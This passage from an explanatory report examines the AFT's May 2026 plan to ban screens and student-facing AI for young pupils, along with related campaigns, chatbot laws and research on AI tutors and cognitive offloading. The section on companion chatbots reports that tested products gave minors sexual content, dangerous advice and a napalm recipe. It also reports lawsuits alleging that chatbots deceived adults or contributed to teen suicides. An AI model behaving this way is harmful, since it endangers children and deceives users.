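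Just before the withdrawal, board members asked about secrecy and cost. Union leaders were also concerned about the contract, and the approaching strike may have made the district more cautious, but the reporting does not support the claim that an AFT local defeated OpenAI. The district described the accounts as being for staff, although the contract did not clearly rule out use by students. If only staff had used them, the May plan's limits on student-facing AI would not have applied.

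San Francisco's earlier demand for classroom limits is closer to the May plan than anything in the St. Paul contract. The demand was more than a year old when the AFT partnered with OpenAI, so if local demands like it influenced the national union, they did so slowly. Neither news report links the San Francisco dispute to Weingarten's speech, nor does her column.

### Los Angeles removes devices from its youngest pupils

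On April 21, 2026, the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to limit screen time in the country's second-largest district. It told district staff to write a policy for the 2026–27 school year that would end digital device use from early education through first grade and cap screen time for older grades. Students would no longer be able to choose their own YouTube videos on school devices. The board also ordered a public report on all the district's existing classroom technology contracts, according to LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin’s Resolution*. OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026) described the aim as eliminating screen time for all elementary students, which goes well beyond the resolution.

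The pressure came from a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens, which had campaigned for more than a year alongside some teachers and students. Its members could point to earlier technology failures in the district. The district promised every student an iPad in 2013 but botched the rollout, and more recently it launched a custom AI chatbot whose developer collapsed amid allegations of mishandling student data. One member, Sandra Martinez Roe, the mother of a fourth grader, told Langreo and Prothero, "We need humans. We don't need AI," and named generative AI as one of her biggest concerns.

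Some teachers also wanted the change. Soffer, a sixth-grade teacher in the district, called the Chromebook "a world of distraction" and said she had to compete with Minecraft for her pupils' attention, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. She prefers paper, but the district requires her to use laptops and online apps for some activities. Richard Culatta, who heads ISTE+ASCD, an education association that supports classroom technology, objected that the board should judge the quality of what pupils do on screens instead of counting minutes.

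Five weeks later, Weingarten proposed a screen ban that would run one grade further, through second grade. The two bans are similar enough that influence is plausible, and a unanimous vote in so large a district must have made her proposal look less risky politically. By then at least 17 states were also considering or had passed bills to restrict digital technology during school hours. Still, only the timing and the similarity suggest that Los Angeles influenced the union, and only on screens, because the resolution set no separate limit on AI. Kelly Gonez, a board member, said after the vote that she looked forward to further conversations about AI.

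### The call for a five-year pause

A coalition led by Fairplay, a Boston nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, pushed most forcefully for limits on AI itself. On April 16, 2026, the coalition called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool through 12th grade. The signers were 120 organizations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). They included parents' groups, pediatricians, therapists, academics and some teachers.

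The coalition wanted schools to keep generative AI away from pupils even after the pause unless the products met five conditions. The products had to improve learning without cognitive offloading or damage to human relationships, and schools could never use them to replace teachers. Another condition covered cheating, and another covered privacy, civil rights and the climate. The remaining condition required products to "demonstrate absolute safety" for students. Hardly anything in a school could meet that standard, so the pause might easily have become permanent.

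Emily Cherkin, one of the statement's writers, told Gioino (2026), in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young*, that children who use generative AI may not only offload the work of building skills but never build them, and would then "have none to offload." Supporters planned a rally that same day at City Hall in New York, where the UFT and the Academy are based, to call for a two-year ban in the city's schools. Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner on the school system's AI working group, complained that officials had refused to give the group a list of the AI products in use, citing nondisclosure agreements with vendors.

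Neither the AFT nor any other teachers' union is listed as a signatory of Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026). Signing would have been awkward because the statement objected to the use in schools of products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Khanmigo, all of which teachers had tried at the union's San Antonio workshop. It also criticized Anthropic, whose terms bar users under 18, because its models power MagicSchool AI, a common classroom platform. Benjamin Riley, who had criticized the Academy's priorities in 2025, signed the statement.

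Weingarten's plan came six weeks later. She shared the coalition's concern about cognitive offloading, but her plan would ban student-facing AI only in elementary schools and would let older students use it under a teacher's supervision. There is no direct evidence that the campaign influenced her, but it may have helped her by making a ban limited to elementary schools look moderate. She was careful to present her position as moderate, writing in her June column, "I am not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire."

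## What the May 2026 plan would bar, and what it would allow

Weingarten spoke for nearly an hour at the National Press Club, and much of the speech dealt with how schools should teach and who should pay for them. Only the first two of her ten points limit what pupils may use. In brief, Weingarten called for:

1. No screens for pupils from prekindergarten through second grade.
2. No student-facing AI in elementary schools, supervised use after that, and no companion chatbots until at least age 16.
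3. Active learning, such as projects and career-related work, as the norm in every grade, with school accountability redesigned to match.
4. A solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civics.
5. Attention to well-being, including families' basic needs.
6. Protection for intellectual property and academic freedom, and support for teachers in making classroom decisions about technology.
7. A "gold standard" for privacy and safety that AI companies must meet to work in schools.
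8. A research consortium that takes no money from the industries it studies.
9. Adequate state and federal funding for schools.
10. A "tech tax" on large technology companies.

Weingarten did not define "student-facing" or "elementary school", and she gave no start date, although according to the union's press release she demanded an "immediate end" to student-facing AI in elementary schools. In July, convention delegates adopted the restrictions in the AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They changed some of the wording but left the same terms undefined.

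### No screens through second grade

The first point reads "No screens (including online assessments) for students in prekindergarten through second grade". It allows exceptions for "a compelling reason", such as, in the speech's example, a pupil with special needs. The delegates' version is a little tighter, allowing exceptions only for pupils with disabilities or "other compelling educational needs". A district might call the lower cost of online tests a compelling reason to use them, but could hardly call it an educational need.

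The ban on online tests is stricter than New York City's policy. The city also keeps individual devices away from children through second grade, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, by schools chancellor Kamar Samuels, exempts assessments, including the short screening tests that schools use to find struggling readers. Under Weingarten's plan, schools would have to give those tests on paper or in person.

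Weingarten didn't explain why the ban should stop at second grade. The resolution argues that children that young learn best through play, conversation and movement, but this is presumably also true of many eight-year-olds. One practical reason to stop there is that state testing starts in third grade and increasingly happens on computers. Chalkbeat reported that some districts allow devices from third grade for that reason. Utah went a year further and, according to *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026), was the only state with a law against screen time from kindergarten through third grade, with limited exceptions.

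Weingarten argued for a single rule in an interview before the speech. She said parents were increasingly telling her that they planned to opt their children out of screens at school, and she wondered how anyone could teach a class split in half, according to NBC News' *Teachers union president calls for limits on AI and screen time*. This is a reason to treat all the children in a class alike, but it doesn't settle whether they should all use the devices or all put them away. Jones and Beam, who study family technology policy at Georgetown University, also noticed that the ten points leave out parents, although Weingarten said in the speech that parents must have "a real say".

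### No student-facing AI in elementary school

The plan's second point would bar student-facing AI in elementary schools. Weingarten wanted to prevent harm and to build skills such as persistence and forming relationships. For older pupils, educators would have to supervise all student-facing AI, "including digital literacy efforts."

She did not say how close the supervision must be. It could mean that a teacher walks around the room, or that a teacher reads every exchange between student and chatbot afterward. Homework is a problem because no educator is present when a seventh grader uses an assigned AI tutor at home. New York City avoids this problem with one math program it is testing in high schools by letting students use it only in class.

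Weingarten's wording covers every kind of AI that pupils operate themselves, whereas New York restricts only generative AI. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that even generative AI is hard to separate from other software. It now runs some predictive text, translation and read-aloud programs, and features in graphics tools such as Canva. Google Search shows AI summaries by default. The Los Angeles district told students not to interact with these summaries, but students can hardly avoid seeing them.

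Lee expected "weird, unexpected edge cases". Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a parents' group on AI in schools, said that giving up on a ban because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument". She has a point, since a school can switch off chatbots and AI tutors before deciding what to do about predictive text. But a fourth-grade teacher whose class searches the web could not comply with the plan as Weingarten worded it.

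### No companion chatbots before 16

Weingarten asked for "a total ban" on "social companion" chatbots "until at least age 16", and defined them as "computer programs that simulate human relationships". Schools can't enforce most of this ban because, as Jones and Beam pointed out, children often use companions outside school hours. A full ban would require a law or a decision by the companies.

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. In its survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so at least several times a month. The survey excluded homework helpers, but *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds* (Perez, 2025) explains that its definition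 could include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them for personal conversation.

A survey that fall produced much lower numbers. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The 72% figure is therefore probably a poor measure of how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a chatbot. Common Sense Media's narrower finding, that 33% had used companions for social interaction and relationships, is closer to what Weingarten wants to ban, though it also counts role-playing and conversation practice.

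The same survey gives some evidence of harm. Among teenagers who used companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a bot said or did, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). About a third had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. But 80% spent more time with real friends than with bots, and 67% found conversations with bots less satisfying than those with people. A single survey can't show whether companions cause loneliness or attract teenagers who are already lonely. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that younger teenagers trusted companions significantly more than older teenagers did, which is the best support for an age limit.

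Common Sense Media also tested three companion products, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. All three easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes or dangerous advice, and one companion gave a recipe for napalm, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Weingarten set her limit at 16 and gave no reason for choosing that age. She may have been thinking of Australia's minimum age for social media, also 16, which she had praised in December.

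The most serious evidence comes from individual deaths. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl named Juliana, who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links between its product and teenage suicides. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. These cases make the risk hard to dismiss, although an allegation in a lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death, and individual cases can't show how common such harm is.

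One of the lawsuits, over a teenager who first used ChatGPT for homework help and later died by suicide, also shows a weakness in Weingarten's definition. A ban on companion products might not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. The plan would let a 13-year-old use it in middle school with a teacher present.

New York State's lawmakers avoided this problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026, that bans twelve kinds of chatbot behavior with children under 18, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From January 1, 2027, a chatbot may not pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations with a minor. The law covers nearly any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, whether or not its maker calls it a companion. Companies must also switch off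 the banned features for users whose age they have not checked, and they risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

The law protects 16- and 17-year-olds, whom Weingarten's minimum would leave out, and it covers ChatGPT. But it lets a 12-year-old keep using a chatbot that has the banned features turned off. In September, California instead required developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. In Congress, a Senate committee advanced four children's online safety proposals in August, some of them on chatbots, but the House had already passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless". Meanwhile, McQue reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their main products exempted from state chatbot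 rules.

Some critics oppose age limits altogether. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that age checks and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects to a federal bill on similar grounds in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin would leave more of the decision to parents.

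Parental control is a weak safeguard for children whose parents aren't paying attention to AI. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, 86% used AI, but more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. The critics have a stronger argument about age checks, because any limit requires companies to find out how old their users are. New York tries to reduce the loss of privacy by requiring at least one method that doesn't use government identification and by making companies delete the age data afterward. Weingarten did not mention the privacy problem in her speech.

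### What stays allowed

The plan sets no limits on teachers' own use of AI, so they could still use it to plan lessons, write to parents or translate a worksheet. Under the sixth point, schools should support teachers in using technology and deciding when it belongs in class, though the press release adds that this should happen within "informed state and local policies and guardrails". New York City, by contrast, does not let teachers use AI to grade work or monitor behavior.

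Older pupils could use AI under supervision, and the plan doesn't cap their screen time. Even third graders could keep their laptops if the software had no student-facing AI. This is what Weingarten meant by "not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire." She wants the technology's benefits as well as protection from its harms, and the plan doesn't change the Academy's job.

Her description is accurate for the school system as a whole, but for an eight-year-old at school the plan would be an AI ban, or close to one. Weingarten would restrict children's contact with the software and leave teachers to judge what it produces, so the child might still spend the morning on a reading passage that a chatbot wrote and a teacher printed out.

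### Hard cases

The Spokesman-Review's *In classrooms, teachers put AI tutoring bots to the test* (2023) describes a lesson by Cheryl Drakeford, a third-grade teacher in Newark, New Jersey. She projected a math question that contained the word "consonants", then had her pupils type "What are consonants?" into Khanmigo, an AI tutor, and one read the answer aloud. The plan would bar the pupils from typing the question themselves. It would probably allow Drakeford to type it and show the class the answer, because no pupil would have used AI. In a first-grade classroom, the screen ban would also apply, and Weingarten did not say whether a shared board counts as a screen. New York counts only individual devices and lets teachers use smart boards with a group.

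The plan's screen ban has an exception for special needs, but its sentence on student-facing AI has no exceptions. Read literally, that sentence would bar a fourth grader who can't hold a pencil from using dictation software that runs on AI. Weingarten surely doesn't intend this, since she told NBC News that limits on devices must be flexible for students with disabilities. Schools must in any case provide the technology that a pupil's formal special education plan requires, as Samuels noted when he exempted it from New York's rules. A child who struggles to write but has no such plan would have less protection, as would a child who relies on a translation app while learning English.

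Adaptive reading software is even harder to classify. New York officials said in September that two widely used products would turn off their AI components: Amira, a digital reading tutor used in 222 of the city's schools, and the digital version of Into Reading, an elementary curriculum. The publisher of Into Reading replied that it contained no student-facing AI, Chalkbeat reported. If the country's largest district and a major publisher can't agree on whether a reading program contains student-facing AI, a principal is unlikely to be able to tell from Weingarten's speech. The screen ban would bar such software for the youngest children. In grades three through five, the answer depends on whether "AI" includes older programs that only choose the next exercise based on a pupil's mistakes.

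The plan would allow a fifth-grade lesson in which pupils studied on paper how chatbots work and why they make mistakes. It would bar the lesson if pupils tried out a chatbot, even with a teacher watching, because supervised "digital literacy efforts" begin only after elementary school. In a district where fifth grade belongs to middle school, the plan would allow the chatbot lesson too.

### The visit to Newark

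The day before the speech, Weingarten saw Khanmigo in use at Park Elementary School in Newark. Khanmigo is both a tutor for students and an assistant for teachers. Under the plan, a third-grade teacher could use it to plan a lesson, but the pupils couldn't ask it for help. Newark has used it with pupils in grades three through eight since the 2024–25 school year.

Newark Public Schools and Weingarten described the visit differently. In its press release, the district quoted Weingarten calling it "a very instructive visit" and reported that students praised the tutor, Khanmigo. One said that its way of breaking down questions had helped them "learn new things". In June, Weingarten remembered a very quiet classroom that was "basically a super duper tutoring center", according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026). She said the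 students had told her that Khanmigo reinforced their skills but taught them nothing new. She saw them get excited only when a teacher took a few of them aside for a science experiment.

The district and Weingarten each had reasons to remember the visit as they did. The district had just won an award from Khan Academy, which makes Khanmigo, and Weingarten had just called for an end to what she had been shown. She had told the superintendent, Roger León, beforehand what she was about to say, so the visit can't have led to the plan. The visit was also awkward for the union, which had itself promoted Khanmigo.

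A quiet room is poor evidence of whether children are learning. The district's evidence isn't much better. It claimed in 2024 that math scores rose among pupils who used the tool, but it hasn't published the data. Weingarten treated reinforcement as a criticism, yet Jared Cooney Horvath, the neuroscientist whose work she cited in the speech, has defended something close to it. When a teacher asked him about using AI for feedback on students' writing, he said he saw "no problem" with using AI to recap material once students know it, according to the teacher's account in Edutopia.

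The children she met may have been past the elementary grades. Park runs from prekindergarten through eighth grade, and the students in the press release talked about scientific notation and the Pythagorean theorem, which American schools usually teach in eighth grade. The plan would end their use of Khanmigo if "elementary school" covers every grade in the building, but they could continue under supervision if it means only the lower grades.

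### Passive lessons or devices

Lisa Nielsen, who has worked in public schools since 1997, agreed with much of the plan but thought it was wrong to blame devices. "Devices are not the enemy of active learning," she wrote in Tech & Learning's *Devices Down Is the Wrong Goal*. "Passive, drill-and-kill learning is." She argued that a worksheet is the same exercise on a Chromebook as on paper, so taking away the Chromebook doesn't improve it. She would let young children use screens for a clear purpose with an adult's guidance. She worried that an exception for special needs would stigmatize the children who used it. She also expected wealthier families to keep buying devices and AI tools for use at home, so that poorer children would lose the most.

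The AFT had taken a similar view earlier in 2026. According to NBC News, it endorsed a letter in which groups representing school administrators, librarians and technology staff warned that pulling back on educational technology would leave students less prepared.

Weingarten responds that the restrictions are only part of the plan. "This can't simply be a call for what should stop," she told NBC News, and she wants projects, debate, music and play to fill the time. Nielsen mostly agrees with her on this, and called active learning the plan's strongest part. They disagree about whether schools need to remove the devices to achieve it.

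The better argument for a ban is that schools have been bad at telling good technology from bad. Lina Eroh, who works at a foundation that funds education groups, including some that use AI, opposes broad bans because they could take virtual tutoring away from struggling young readers. But *Is the Backlash Against Tech in Schools Going Too Far?* (Eroh, 2026) also cites a study that found evidence of any impact for only one in five tools built for education. When so few tools have evidence of impact, a simple rule for the youngest children may do less damage than asking every school to judge every product.

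A simple rule will still bar some good uses. A second grader who records a story on a tablet for her grandparents is doing the kind of active work that both Nielsen and Weingarten want, but the plan wouldn't allow it. Weingarten can suggest other activities for the child, but she hasn't explained what harm the recording does.

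## The argument that AI does students' thinking for them

Adults let tools do their thinking all the time, a habit called cognitive offloading, and usually lose nothing they care about. For students, whether offloading does harm depends largely on whether they have already learned what the tool does for them. A tenth grader who uses a calculator in a physics problem skips long division she already knows how to do and has more time for the physics. A third grader who uses one while learning division misses what the lesson is meant to teach.

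Offloading thinking to AI differs from cheating because it need not break a rule. A student can do it with her teacher's permission and still learn less than she would have alone.

In her June column for the AFT, Weingarten complained that instead of working through a challenge, "students turn to a chatbot for an effortless answer." The argument for keeping chatbots out of elementary schools is roughly that learning takes effort, which a chatbot lets pupils avoid, and that young children, unlike older students, haven't yet learned skills they can fall back on.

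Hardly anyone disputes that learning takes effort. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for practice that feels harder but makes learning last, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it. Even Microsoft, the Academy's largest funder, warns in its research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), that AI can hold back analysis and reasoning if students use it to "bypass the necessary struggle." But some effort is wasted, as when a child who can't read a math problem learns little math from struggling with it. The disagreements are over whether chatbots mostly remove useful effort, and whether young children lose the most when that happens.

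### The Turkish experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in a scientific journal in 2025, reports an experiment that tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups for four 90-minute math sessions in fall 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

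The groups differed only in what they used during the practice period. One had the textbook and class notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, contains the scores behind the published percentages, which the table puts on a scale of 0 to 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the textbook group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

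| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, the textbook group averaged 28.4 points. GPT Base students scored 13.7 points (48%) higher, and GPT Tutor students scored 36.1 points (127%) higher. On the exam, which was very hard, the textbook group averaged 32.1 points out of 100, and the GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower. The widely quoted "17% worse" is that 5.4-point difference as a share of the textbook group's score. Given the margin of error, the true loss was probably between 1 and 10 points.

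GPT Tutor's students did about as well on the exam as students who had only a textbook, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not improve exam results. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought both chatbots were very successful. Students were also mistaken, since those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

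The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. To check whether the wrong answers had misled students, they compared problems that GPT Base usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. Its logical errors, by far the most common kind, made no clear difference to how students did on the matching exam problem, though its arithmetic errors may have hurt a little. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch."

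That is probably right, but the experiment can't quite prove it. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it withheld answers, and it had access to the correct ones. No group used a chatbot with only one of these safeguards. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school math, which reduces one possible source of harm, but students are also more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is nearly always right.

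The experiment covered one subject in one school, and students took each exam soon after practicing, so the results are weak evidence about lasting effects. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering." The experiment does not rule out that a well-designed tutor could help.

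### How often students let AI do the work

Weingarten wants children to build persistence, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) measured something close to it in a set of experiments. The largest had 667 American adults, recruited online. Some worked through 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. They then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 71% of these, against 77% for people who had never had the assistant. The AI group also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance.

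An earlier experiment in the set found wider gaps. Participants who had used AI solved 57% of the problems, against 73% for those who hadn't, and skipped 20%, against 11%. But the experiment excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, and AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion, so the larger experiment is better evidence.

Of the participants with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Liu and colleagues let participants choose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, although the groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. The study also differed from school because participants received the same pay whether or not they tried, and they were adults who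 had presumably learned fractions in elementary school.

An October 2026 trial had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI. On a test taken right afterward without AI, students from those labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, but this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the initial gain came from more students in the AI labs breaking the rules during the first test.

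Of the Middlebury students who used the chatbot, 61% used it only to explain things, 9% only to write for them, and 27% for both. The group that had it write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but that advantage was gone when everyone wrote another essay unaided a week later.

The results may differ from those in Turkey partly because the tasks were different. Once a chatbot has solved an equation, a student can copy the answer without doing any math, but an explanation of gene editing still has to be read and understood. These students were also undergraduates who knew how to study. A ten-year-old with a worksheet is in a situation more like the Turkish students', but has had less practice working alone.

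Outside experiments, teenagers often seem to have AI do their work for them. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students took up AI, they finished their homework 30% faster and scored 18% higher on it, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. About 80% of the AI users finished homework very quickly and got high marks on it, which suggests that they were copying. Exam scores fell only a little among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

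The fall in monthly exam scores is similar in size to the loss in Turkey, and this study tracked students for far longer. But students chose when to start using AI and reported it themselves, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A student who was losing interest in school might well start using AI at the same time, so the study is probably less reliable on the size of the loss than on its pattern.

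American data show a similar pattern in math. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are awkward to paste. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, while time on graphing problems hardly changed, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

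College students also answered only about 60% of word problems correctly on supervised placement tests, down from 80%. Their graphing scores held steady, which makes pandemic learning loss an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not see whether students had a chatbot open, but it is hard to think of what else would affect only the problems that are easy to paste into one.

### The MIT brain study

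The most dramatic claims about offloading come from a small 2025 MIT Media Lab study. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also had trouble recalling what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use. The researchers called this "cognitive debt."

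*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the final session of the MIT study, and the evidence for lingering effects depends on them. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued for a more conservative reading of the results. People who do less of a task would also be expected to show less brain activity during it, which doesn't show that they have lost any ability. The poor recall is more relevant to schools, but the Turkish experiment is much better evidence on learning. Supporters of the May plan would lose very little by not citing the MIT study.

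### The case for AI tutors

Tutoring by a person is one of the more reliable ways to help a struggling pupil, but few schools can afford it for everyone, so many children would have no tutor without an AI one. A teacher with 25 pupils can't answer each of them the moment they get stuck, and parents differ widely in how much help they can give at home.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested the idea in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks, where they practiced English in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and not just give answers, then walked around to keep students on task.

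At the end, students who had won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The lottery winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary English exam.

The control group had no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 hours of additional English practice with a teacher in the room. Only 422 of the 657 students with a place and 337 of the 671 without one took the final test. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues allowed for this uneven dropout. Their estimate that six weeks produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling is less useful elsewhere, because it partly reflects how slowly these students normally progress.

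A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone tested AI tutoring without adding teaching time. Google's LearnLM team had some seventh- and eighth-grade math classes use Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring feature, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while other classes kept their normal lessons. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on a test taken without AI, based on 1,423 pupils in 48 classrooms. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its trial plan in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

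Human tutors can also check an AI's work before a pupil sees it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors supervised Google's LearnLM as it helped secondary pupils in UK classrooms, and approved the vast majority of its draft messages unedited. The researchers had given it questions with precise answers and vetted explanations of common errors, so its task was easier than that of a chatbot that must help with anything a pupil asks about.

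Weingarten wants schools to replace AI with active learning. The most awkward result for her comes from a university physics course, where an AI tutor that researchers had designed for the purpose outperformed active learning in class, according to the review of earlier work in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). This was a single trial with university students, but it means schools can't assume that a good project will always teach more than a good tutor program.

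Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 randomized trials that compared students with and without AI and then tested them unaided. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. The typical education program in a large collection of trials achieves 0.10, and human tutoring about 0.29. Most of the 14 trials involved university students, and the average includes the Turkish result. So AI has helped more often than it has harmed when someone organized its use and measured what students learned. The Chinese and ALEKS data, which come from ordinary, mostly unsupervised use, look much worse.

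Some reviews report larger benefits. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a review of AI in math teaching that is updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and reports an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations. This figure may be so much higher partly because the review includes studies that did not assign students at random. The gains were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction, a finding that both supporters of AI tutors and the union can cite.

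This field has produced a lot of poor research, and claims of large gains deserve particular suspicion. An audit described by Strohmaier and colleagues found serious faults in all 14 reviews it examined. In April 2026, Springer Nature retracted a heavily cited 2025 review that had reported substantial benefits from ChatGPT because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis," according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

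### What is known about children under 11

Very little of this evidence concerns the children the elementary ban would cover. The youngest students in the Turkish experiment were in ninth grade, and the youngest in the Chinese and Sierra Leonean studies were in seventh.

The ALEKS records include fifth graders, who are usually 10 or 11. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found no detectable change in how long they spent on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, while middle schoolers' time fell by 9%. So offloading was not yet visible in fifth-grade math on this program. The most likely reasons are that younger children had less access to chatbots or hadn't thought of using them. Neither would protect them if a school gave them a chatbot. The researchers also measured learning only among students entering college.

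A small trial tested an AI program that writes computer code with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those who used it completed far more during training, but did no better or worse than the others on a test straight afterward, and possibly a little better a week later, according to Contractor and Reyes. The trial included too few children across this age range to show how the youngest fared.

Strohmaier and colleagues estimated larger gains in primary education than at later stages, though they call the evidence for this difference only moderate. If the difference holds up, the union's assumption about young children is wrong, at least for math programs that a teacher or researcher has planned. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary math teaching, describes one study in which a ChatGPT-based program improved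 primary pupils' work on word problems, and treats the result as promising but not enough to generalize from. The same paper also predicts that young children will be worse at questioning what a chatbot tells them, because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. This worry is sensible, but it is based on reasoning about children's development, not on a trial.

Studies of older people give mixed support to the idea that weaker learners have less to fall back on. In Nigeria, students with better earlier grades gained more from the chatbot. In a study of patent lawyers that Contractor and Reyes cite, practice with an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. According to the research network CEPR's summary of the Chinese study, losses were especially large among younger students, which fits the union's argument, but also among high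 achievers, which doesn't.

A trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI program that suggests what a human tutor might say next, did include younger pupils, from grades 3 to 8. According to *LLM Support for Tutors*, 66% of pupils passed the test at the end of a lesson when their tutors had the program, compared with 62% when they didn't, but end-of-year exams showed no significant gain. The May plan would allow this kind of program in third grade because the child talks only to the human tutor.

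### A ban, better tools or supervision

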